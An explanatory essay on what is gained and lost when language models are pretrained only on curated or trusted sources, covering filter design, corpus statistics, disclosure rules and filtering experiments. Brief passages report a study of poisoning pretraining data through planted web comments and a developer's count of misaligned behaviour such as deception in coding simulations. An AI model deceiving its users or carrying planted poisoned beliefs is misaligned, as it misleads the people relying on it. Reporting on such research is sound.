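# What is lost when AI models are trained only on curated, trusted sources

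## What training only on trusted sources means

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, called its training corpus. Developers take most of this writing from the public web and discard much of it before training. Training only on trusted sources is more selective, because the model learns only from publishers, sites or collections that a curator has approved. The curator approves each source before judging any single document in it. Developers who do this hope to make the model more accurate and its behaviour safer, and to use other people's writing lawfully. But the model may be able to do less, cover fewer languages and communities, or represent a narrower range of opinion.

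In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text across the whole corpus and picks up most of its knowledge of the world. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that behaves as its developer intends. The argument about trusted sources mostly concerns pretraining, though a developer can also limit a finished model to trusted sources when it looks up documents to answer a question.

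### From crawl to corpus

A corpus begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, growing by three to five billion each month. The pages vary too much in quality for developers to use them unfiltered.

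Albalak and colleagues split every selection method into two parts. A utility function v gives each document x a number, and a selection mechanism turns that number into a decision. For example, if v(x) is the estimated probability that x is a Wikipedia article, the mechanism might keep x whenever v(x) is above 0.9. Filtering can only keep or drop a document, while mixing can also repeat it.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the process for Beam, a current model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages from third-party providers and Common Crawl. It extracted the text from each page and removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. It then used small classifiers to pick out mathematics, code, and other science and engineering, and a language identifier to split the rest into English and non-English.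 Within each group, it compared overlapping runs of tokens (words or pieces of words) to find and remove near-duplicates.

Reflection's staff next applied rules about measurable properties such as document length and average word length. Finally, they applied a quality filter, which is a rule or classifier that scores documents and keeps those above a threshold. For English web text, they wrote a prompt for judging quality, had a large language model use it to label several hundred thousand documents, and trained a much smaller classifier on the labels to score the remaining documents with less compute. They built the classifiers for code and science in much the same way. They did not apply a quality filter to mathematics pages.

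| Text remaining after each step | Technical and English web text (trillion tokens) | General English web text alone (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by subject and language | 111.0 | 100.8 |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 52.7 | 47.0 |
| Rules | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| Quality classifiers | 9.7 | 6.7 |

A filter's retention rate is the share of text it keeps, either overall or from one group of writers. For general English text in Beam, the rate is about 7% counting from the sorted pages and about 14% counting from what remains after near-duplicates are removed. The second figure better indicates what a model misses, since another copy of a page adds little.

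After filtering, developers choose how much of each kind of text to use in training. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones. English web text and code each made up about 35% of the mixture, science and engineering 24%, and web text in all other languages combined 5%. Training went through the code 2.3 times on average but through the multilingual web text only 0.71 times, so it left out some non-English text that had passed every filter.

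To test whether a filter helps, developers train small models with and without it and compare their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text (lower is better). They weigh the loss against the computing used, counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Reflection fitted a curve L(C) = aC^b + c, with b negative, to the loss L that its baseline reached with C FLOPs. It used the curve to estimate how many FLOPs the baseline would have needed to match the loss of the altered recipe. Compute efficiency is that number divided by the FLOPs the altered recipe actually used. On general web text, Reflection's own quality classifier had a compute efficiency of 1.35 relative to a popular open one. The result depends on the text in the test set, so the loss does not measure the effect of leaving a community's writing out of the training corpus if the test set lacks that writing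 too.

### Four practices that go by one name

Taken literally, training only on trusted sources means that a curator draws up a list of approved sources, called an allowlist, and the model is trained on nothing else. Pages are admitted according to the site they appear on, so the training data can include careless pages from listed sites while missing excellent ones published elsewhere.

Builders of web corpora more often keep text that *resembles* approved sources. They choose a reference corpus, a set of texts they accept as good, and train a quality filter to recognise similar text. Pages from any site can pass if they read like the reference corpus. Because the filter scores similarity, not accuracy, a false statement in good prose can score well.

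Developers also disagree about what good text looks like. Reflection tested two widely used open classifiers, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of pages that its staff had chosen as hard cases and labelled good or bad. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, DCLM scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.52, and Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. Because Reflection both labelled the pages and built the top-scoring classifier, I read these scores more as a sign of how much definitions of quality differ than as a ranking.

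Removing harmful content works the opposite way, keeping everything unless something marks it for removal. The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of sources or words that cause removal. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes its use in building ELMOD, a small German-first model. The developers excluded web addresses on an existing list of sites for adult content, malware, phishing, fake news and the like, and then dropped texts in which the proportion of profane words passed a set limit.

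Admitting only openly licensed text is a legal test, and its results can differ from those of the other three. It can admit an unreliable book published under an open licence and exclude a careful newspaper that reserves all its rights. Some developers apply the test to part of a corpus, as Reflection did when it removed source-code files with restrictive licences. Other groups have built whole corpora from openly licensed text.

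Most research on narrowing training data tests filters that select pages resembling trusted text or remove toxic ones, so its results apply only partly to a literal allowlist. An allowlist excludes every good page on unlisted sites, while a resemblance filter can keep some of them. But a resemblance filter can also reject pages from a respected source because they are short, informal or oddly laid out, and an allowlist would keep those.

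Sources can also be restricted at retrieval, the step in which a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. A company can pretrain a model broadly and still limit retrieval to approved sites. This restriction is much easier to undo because changing the list requires no retraining, but it doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. Publishers also have some control at both stages. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a control called Google-Extended, which lets a site withhold its pages from the training of Gemini models and from "grounding", Google's word for this use of retrieved text.

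### The case for narrowing

Developers who want fewer factual errors speak of reliability. Google says it filters for quality to "mitigate risks and improve training data reliability". According to an internal Google email that surfaced in a US court case and was covered in Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* (2025), search signals would help the company "upweight good authoritative pages and downweight the spammy untrustable ones". This mixing by reputation shifts a corpus towards trusted sources without excluding the others.

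Copyright is a separate reason to restrict training sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company consults a US government list of piracy markets when deciding which websites to exclude, and that its crawler is designed to respect robots.txt, the file where site owners list what crawlers should not access. Both measures work as blocklists, so a developer who wanted explicit permission for every text would have to go much further.

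*From Data to Device* describes a profanity filter that ELMOD's developers hoped would "reduce problematic content and improve training quality and model behavior". Albalak and colleagues also list reducing bias and toxicity among the aims of data selection, along with saving money on training.

The best reason to judge sources instead of documents is the risk of propaganda and deliberate tampering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether text planted in web comments would survive the filters of an open training pipeline, and 47% of the pages carrying comments passed the quality filter. A filter that judges how a page is written is poorly suited to catching well-written falsehoods. An allowlist would exclude most of the places where strangers can post, as long as the approved sites have no open comment sections.

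The remedy depends on which of these reasons a developer has. A developer worried about copyright can check licences, and one worried about toxicity can use blocklists, and both can still train on the open web. Only distrust of unknown authors leads naturally to an allowlist.

### What developers disclose

Reflection's level of detail is unusual. Albalak and colleagues complained in 2024 that knowledge of data selection had become concentrated in a few organisations, many of which do not share it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 came out in 2025 with model cards (the short documents that accompany a release) that described the training data only very briefly, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* pointed out.

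European law has since led to a little more disclosure. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) set a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries, and the baseline is low. According to the Spanish government's open-data portal datos.gob.es (2025), providers give the size of their data in wide bands, and the highest band for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens. They must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data they used in that medium.

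OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra in the top band for text. It lists Common Crawl, its own crawler, partners' data, users' conversations and synthetic text, all of which it describes as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It describes the sites it crawled only by category, such as "community and general-interest sites". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also puts the model in the top band and names Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed data and "acquired physical texts". The template asks for the most relevant domain names, but Anthropic gives types of site and the endings .com, .org and .net. It covers the removal of illegal content in one sentence, which lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" without explaining any of them. Google names no public dataset. None of the three companies states what its quality filter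 treats as good text, where the threshold lies or how much the filter removes.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, grades these summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by August 2026 no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, and most that used Common Crawl had not said which version. AIAL's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries and lists 46 more models that appear to lack one. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's gets a C and a D+. The best marks go to small open developers such as Pleias.

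The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, with fines of up to 3% of annual turnover as a last resort.

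No leading developer is known to train on vetted sources alone, and several have published statements that rule it out for particular models. OpenAI lists "general web content" for GPT-6 Astra and applies the same disclosures to later releases in that model's lifecycle. Anthropic says its crawler may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI reported using all six categories of source in the EU template for Grok 4.5. Outsiders cannot tell from the summaries how narrow the corpora become after filtering, because a company that keeps half of its crawl could file the same summary as one that keeps a twentieth.

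### Questions for the evidence

Capability is the easiest of the possible losses to measure. A smaller, cleaner corpus might make a model better at some tasks and worse at others, and the balance may depend on the model's size and how many times the text is repeated in training.

Coverage concerns whose writing is left out. For example, the model-based filter in *CuraWeb* (2026) removed pages from online communities and pages about games at well above its average rate. Such losses matter little if the removed pages are mainly junk, but they matter a good deal if the same sites also hold the only written record of some group's life.

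Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions that a model can state accurately and does express, and the range of groups that hold them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers' values can enter a model through the way they define a quality filter. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques could serve censors, warns that keyword and domain rules can remove particular facts or historical events from a corpus, and that classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Whether ordinary filtering has such effects by accident is an empirical question.

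Safety is the area where people most hope that narrowing the training data will help, but it is also the area with the least public information. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users intend, such as deception or resisting shutdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data" to grading during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as its predecessor for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI does not say what it changed in the data, and because it changed several things at once, the comparison cannot show how much the data contributed.

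## How a filter built on trusted examples chooses text

When developers want far more text than their trusted sources have published, they usually train a classifier to find similar text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish trusted documents (Wikipedia, books and WebText, an earlier OpenAI collection of web pages) from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. It then used the classifier to favour the Common Crawl pages that looked most like the trusted documents.

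A filter built on trusted examples makes the training text more like the trusted sources up to a point, but a strict filter can make it less like them.

### From examples to a score

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, study a simple version of the method. They start from a reference corpus and a much larger pool of web text called RedPajama-V2, which holds 32 trillion tokens, and then take four steps:

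1. A small language model turns each document into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, such that similar texts get similar lists.
2. The researchers take equal numbers of embeddings from the reference corpus and the pool. They fit a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs the 384 numbers and outputs a value between 0 and 1.
3. The classifier scores the documents in the pool. A score near 1 means that a document looks like part of the reference corpus.
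4. The researchers keep the top-scoring fraction k and discard the rest.

OpenAI used a softer cut for GPT-3. It kept a document with score s if a random number drawn from a Pareto distribution exceeded 1 − s. With the setting that *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) gives for GPT-3, the chance of keeping a document works out to (2 − s)^−9. A document that scores 1 is certain to be kept, one that scores 0.9 has about a 42% chance, and one that scores 0 has about a one in 500 chance. Albalak and colleagues explain that the selection is random because no reference corpus contains examples of every kind of good writing, so some low-scoring documents deserve a chance.

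The cut-off can depend on how much text developers need rather than on how much of the web they consider good. *The Pile* (2021), an early open corpus, used the same rule with an exponent of 3 instead of 9 to reach its target size. This kept 24% of its Common Crawl text, where GPT-3's setting would have kept 6%.

### Why the score is a ratio

Suppose the classifier is as accurate as any classifier could be. Let p_HQ(x) be the density of text like document x in the reference corpus (HQ stands for "high quality"), meaning roughly how common such text is there. Let p_LQ(x) be its density in the web pool. Because the classifier trained on equal numbers from each, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from the reference corpus:

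s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

The likelihood ratio is λ(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p_LQ(x) gives s = λ / (1 + λ), which rises with λ, so sorting documents by score gives the same order as sorting them by likelihood ratio.

| Document | Density in reference corpus | Density on the web | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
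| B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.83 |

Text like A is four times as common among the trusted examples as text like B, but B gets the higher score because text like it is so rare on the web. A might be a plainly written news brief, which trusted publishers produce often and everyone else produces even more often. B might be a formal encyclopedia entry about a mineral. An allowlist doesn't compare documents with the rest of the web, so it would admit both if they appeared on approved sites.

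Researchers knew about this problem before large language models existed. In 2010, Moore and Lewis proposed using a logarithmic form of the same ratio to choose training text for a particular subject. Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, objected that the sentences this method selects may not represent the target text, or even cover it.

Xie and colleagues use coin flips as an example. A pool of flips is 90% heads, and someone wants to select ten that look like flips of a fair coin. The ratio of target to pool frequency is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for tails and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for heads, so taking the ten flips with the highest ratios produces ten tails. Xie and colleagues instead use importance resampling, which draws flips at random with probabilities proportional to their ratios. In their simulation with a pool of 500 flips, this produced 50% heads on average.

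Real classifiers fall short of the ideal one and can pick up any feature that happens to separate the trusted examples from the web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues used one reference corpus with unusually short documents, and the classifier trained on it gave short web pages higher scores. Changing the lengths of the trusted examples did not remove this bias. It went away only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web pages in the classifier's training set.

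A page's style can also affect whether a filter selects it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three open classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. At a common threshold, between 5% and 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. These classifiers were trained on a language model's ratings of educational value, not on a reference corpus, so the percentages may not apply to filters built on trusted examples. Still, a classifier trained directly on Wikipedia has at least as much opportunity to learn Wikipedia's style.

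### Better test scores, worse imitation

Nait Saada and colleagues tested how filtering affects models by training some with 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. They tried several reference corpora, including OpenOrca (three million model-written answers), KnowledgePile (a million informative documents) and OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages). None of these is a list of trusted publishers. For each corpus they varied k, always leaving enough text to train on without repetition.

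Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was OpenWebMath, where the strictest filter lowered accuracy again. The paper attributes this drop to overly specialised pages.

They also measured each model's loss on the reference corpus. As the filter became stricter, this loss fell and then rose for every reference corpus except one made from ARC-Easy questions. If filtering worked by imitation, the loss should have kept falling. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference corpus worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

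The standard interpretation of such a rise in loss is that the training text has moved further from the reference corpus. If a model learned its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference corpus would be the sum of that corpus's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is in itself, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the training text departs from the reference corpus. Filtering the web cannot change the entropy, so any rise in loss would come from the divergence. Small models learn far from perfectly, so their loss is only a rough guide to the divergence.

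The likelihood ratio offers an explanation. Say the filter keeps every document whose ratio is at least τ. Within the kept text, a document's density is p_LQ(x) / Z, where Z is the fraction of the pool that survives. Since p_LQ(x) equals p_HQ(x) / λ(x), the same density can be written as

p_HQ(x) × 1 / (Z λ(x)) when λ(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The filtered corpus is a reweighted version of the reference corpus in which everything below τ has zero weight. With τ = 1, text like document A disappears, however typical it is of trusted sources. The filter therefore drops whatever part of the trusted examples resembles the ordinary web.

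Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by sorting KnowledgePile into tenths according to its own classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. Averaging the loss across all ten produced the U-shaped curve. The top tenths' embeddings were also closer to those of ARC-Easy's questions, which would account for the better test results.

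The paper adds that the web-like part of a reference corpus is probably its weaker part, because the web is so noisy. That is plausible for a million documents gathered by machine, but less obvious for a newspaper archive, where the web-like part might include readers' letters and interviews in everyday speech. A gain on science questions is little evidence of how valuable those letters and interviews are.

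If the account is right, a method that closely matches the reference corpus should achieve lower loss than the classifier but do worse on tests. Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the classifier with a form of importance sampling, using OpenOrca as the reference. Xie and colleagues got a different result with Wikipedia and books as the target. Training on their resampled text gave an average score of 82.3 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 81.5 for the text the classifier scored highest. The two experiments are hard to compare because Xie and colleagues used an older kind of model and trained it further on each test's own examples. Still, discarding the ordinary part of a trusted corpus may not always help.

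### Filtered web text against the trusted set

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* claims that filtered web text can be better training data than the trusted set, even when the trusted set is large enough to train on. The model trained on filtered text reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the trusted set.

The "trusted set" in this experiment was itself web text, however. No ordinary reference corpus was big enough, so the researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool and treated that as the trusted set. They then trained a new classifier on it and selected the top 1%. This second, much stricter round of filtering improved on the first, but the researchers had no equally large library of vetted books and journals to compare with the filtered web pages.

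Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, come closer to testing real curated sources. They replaced a third of each of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the average score on 22 tasks rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for a loosely filtered corpus, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for web text that had passed their best classifier. At least for models with about a billion parameters, adding respected sources helped when the web text was poor and did slight harm when it was already well filtered.

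That best classifier owed little to respected sources. Li and colleagues compared reference corpora using a larger model of seven billion parameters:

| Reference corpus | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Instruction-style examples and popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and web pages, similar to GPT-3's mix | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 |

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the winning corpus consisted of conversations with GPT-4. Text in question-and-answer form may help because the tests consist of questions. The examples that improve test scores most are not necessarily the ones a librarian would trust.

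Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether a classifier's score measures quality in any general sense. They proposed that one dataset is cleaner than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling the order of tokens in some documents, but it did not hold for classifier scores. Models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5%, possibly because the middling documents were more varied. They conclude that small trusted sets are more useful for guiding a filter than for training a model, and that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

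### What happens to a group's share

Whatever a filter's merits, simple arithmetic gives its effect on any group of writers. Let q be the group's share of the pool, r_g the retention rate for its text, and r the retention rate overall. After filtering, the group's share is

q × r_g / r

In a pool of a million pages, a group that wrote 2% has 20,000 pages. If the filter keeps 4% of the group's pages and 10% of all pages, 800 of the group's pages remain among 100,000. The group's share falls from 2% to 0.8%, a drop of 60%, while the number of its pages falls by 96%. A developer can partly make up for the lower share by repeating the surviving pages, but repetition cannot restore anything that appeared only in the 19,200 removed pages.

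The formula also holds for allowlists, where r_g is the fraction of the group's pages that appear on approved sites. If none do, the group's share is zero and the developer has no pages from that group to repeat.

For a filter built on trusted examples, the likelihood ratio limits r_g. Suppose a group wrote 2% of the web but only 0.5% of the reference corpus. The ratios of its web pages must then average 0.5/2 = 0.25. If the cut-off is τ = 5, no more than one in twenty of those pages can reach it, since a larger fraction would push the average above 0.25. This assumes an ideal classifier, but it shows how a group's scarcity in the trusted examples limits how much of its web text the filter can keep.

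When several filters run in sequence, the group's share is q multiplied by r_g / r for each filter, with both rates measured on the text that reached that filter. In the Beam corpus, rules kept 32% of the general English text left after near-duplicates were removed, and the quality classifier kept 45% of what passed the rules. If a group's text survived each of these two steps at four-fifths of the average rate, together they would cut the group's share to 64% of what it was, and a third filter with the same effect would cut it to 51%.

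Two filters do less damage together when they penalise the same thing, because the pages that pass one will mostly pass the other. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus, found little overlap of this kind. It sorted web pages into three bands by their similarity to Wikipedia, and the corpus's filtering rules left the proportions in each band unchanged. A classifier that favours Wikipedia-like text would therefore remove many pages that such rules keep.

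A developer can also directly set the share of text that comes from each kind of page. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and format, fixed the share for each combination, and used the quality filter only to choose pages within each one. With the filter from *DataComp-LM*, this raised average accuracy on nine tests from 55.1% to 56.1%. They picked the shares to suit two of those tests, not to protect any group, but a developer could use the same technique to protect one.

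### Whether the lost text was useful

The formula gives the amount of text that a group loses, but not how much a model would have learned from it.

Test scores give only a partial answer, because the text that helps most depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues estimated the best mixture of topics for MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and for HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations. The MMLU mixture was 26% science and technology and 1% home and hobbies, while the HellaSwag mixture was 2% and 17%. A filter tuned to either test would discard text that helps with the other, and neither measures knowledge of a particular community.

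Whether filtering helps may also depend on the model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than every filtered version of it.

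## Experiments that vary how much web text is removed

The first experiments to compare stricter and looser versions of a filter found that filtering could be too strict. Larger experiments in 2024 gave strong support for strict filtering, and open developers widely adopted it. Research from 2026 has reopened the question by examining what happens when a model is large enough to use up the filtered text. Almost all of these experiments tested quality filters. The closest to a test of an allowlist is a 2023 experiment that removed whole sources.

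### Early evidence of over-filtering

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a classifier with a randomised cut-off. Gao made six training sets from Common Crawl, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Gao drew on more raw pages when the filter was stricter, so every set held 40 gigabytes and any difference between the models came from the kind of text, not the amount.

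Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, the most heavily filtered text did not produce the best model. Gao blamed the fall on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. The classifier had learned to recognise pages like those in OpenWebText2, an open imitation of OpenAI's WebText, so a strict cut-off favoured pages with the same superficial features.

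To check this, Gao estimated how much of each training set resembled books. The share stayed level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents and then fell sharply, whereas a filter that selected good writing in general should have raised it. The share resembling biomedical abstracts began to fall even earlier, so the filter, which was trained on one respectable kind of text, was removing at least two others.

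Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They filtered C4, a lightly cleaned copy of Common Crawl, with the quality classifier Google had used for its PaLM model, which took Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference corpus. They then gave every model the same further training in question answering and compared the scores with those of a model trained on all of C4.

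| Share of C4 kept | Change in average score (%) | Academic questions (%) | Questions about books (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | +6.4 | −2.2 |
| 84% | +1.0 | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| 73% | +1.2 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| 46% | +0.7 | +0.8 | −6.7 |

The lightest filter improved performance most. A curator could not have predicted the effects on individual subjects from the classifier's ratings. Models did worse on questions about books at every threshold, even though the classifier rated books highly. Light filtering helped most on academic and biomedical questions, even though the classifier gave writing in those fields low ratings.

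Longpre and colleagues also removed pages that an automatic scorer marked as profane, insulting or threatening. Removing 2% of C4 this way made almost no difference, but removing 39% lowered the average score by 2.7%. The resulting models produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. Having less text to train on may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, since the quality filter removed even more of C4 without lowering the average.

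To test the effect of removing whole sources, Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine groups and retrained a model without each group in turn. Removing Common Crawl, 27% of the text, lowered the average score by 4.8%. Removing books, only 7% of the text, lowered it by 2.7%, while removing Wikipedia lowered it by 0.3%. Scores on academic questions fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl but rose by 2.2% without the academic papers. The researchers suggest that the web and books cover so many subjects that they include much of the academic material too.

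A curator who dropped the general crawl and kept every specialist collection would therefore have made the most harmful of the nine deletions. But Common Crawl was also the largest group, so the experiment cannot fully separate the value of its variety from that of its size.

### How strict filtering became standard

The evidence for strict filters comes largely from two open datasets from 2024. Li and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and varied only the data. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the top 10% of pages, as ranked by their best classifier, averaged 41.0 on 22 tasks, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. They used the 10% cut-off to build DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens. A model trained mostly on this dataset scored 64% on the MMLU exam, close to the 66% scored by Meta's Llama 3 8B, and training it took about 15% as much computing.

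In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues created FineWeb-Edu by reducing 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text to 1.3 trillion that a classifier rated as educational. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on MMLU and ARC than models trained on the same number of tokens from the larger collection. Lowering the required rating from 3 to 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

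*SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the FineWeb-Edu filter gave higher scores on educational tests, while the DCLM-Baseline filter gave higher scores on two tests of common sense. The developers attributed the difference to DCLM's more conversational text and trained their small open model on a mixture of both.

Raw text was plentiful in these experiments. In Li and colleagues' standard set-ups, the pool held about 57 times as many tokens as the model would train on, so a filter could discard 98% of the pool and still leave enough for one pass. The experiments are a fair test of which pages to use when computing is the limit, but they don't test what happens when the good pages run out. Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked in much the same order whether they were used to train small models or larger ones, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. But they enlarged the pool in step with the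 training run, so text was no scarcer for the larger models.

### Repeating the good text

A developer who runs out of filtered text can train on it again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) used more than 400 training runs to measure how this repetition affects a model's loss. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

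They summarised their results in a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U |
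| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 10 | 7.8 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 100 | 16.0 × U |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text, but no amount of repetition is worth more than about 16 times as much text. By this estimate, repeating FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens could never be worth more than training on about 21 trillion unique tokens of similar quality. The limit of 16 comes from models trained on C4 and may differ for other text.

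The formula treats all tokens as equally good, so it can't be used to predict when to switch from repeating good pages to using new but worse ones. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested this choice directly in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. DCLM-Baseline is roughly the best-scoring tenth of RefinedWeb, a less strictly filtered collection, so they could compare ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb.

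A model of 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.489 after ten passes over a small part of DCLM-Baseline, compared with 0.550 after training on the same number of fresh tokens. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation, raised the score to 0.523, recovering more than half of the loss. With this adjustment, ten passes over the strict selection beat one pass over RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than computing power, because a few passes over the looser collection would then be better than very many over the strict one.

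They also tried a less drastic method than a cut-off when text was scarce, repeating the best documents up to five times and using fewer copies of lower-scoring ones. This scored 41.2 on the 22 tasks, compared with 40.4 when they used five copies of the best documents and dropped the rest.

The expected reversal had already appeared in models that match images to captions. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that kept about 10% of them. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored an average of 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tasks than the one trained on unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million examples, the model trained on unfiltered data scored higher. By then the other model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

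Goyal and colleagues modelled this by assuming that an example's usefulness halves after a fixed number of repetitions. They concluded that the right filter depends on how much computing the training will use. But the models they studied learn by comparing pairs with one another, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, so the point of reversal does not carry over to language models.

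### Training on the raw crawl

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, extends the question to language models and the extreme case of no filtering. The researchers drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Share of the sample kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
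| Little repetition within the page | 45.3% |
| Confidently identified as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three rules and others) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version until more training seemed unhelpful or too expensive, and recorded the lowest loss each version could reach. Unlike the equal-token comparisons of 2024, this experiment was meant to estimate how much a model can learn from a body of text with unlimited computing.

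With little compute, training on the raw sample gave the worst results. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on the raw sample than on the first four filtered versions. For larger models, the raw sample overtook filtered versions, and did so earlier as model size increased. From 330 million parameters upwards, it eventually beat all five. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the raw sample.

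DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it had only about 14 million tokens, 2.1% of the sample. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the raw sample still gave better results with enough training.

The result is more surprising because of the text used for testing. The researchers averaged the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational texts. All three are clean and in English, while more than 70% of the raw sample had failed the English filter. Models trained on the raw crawl therefore predicted clean English better than models trained on clean English selected from that crawl.

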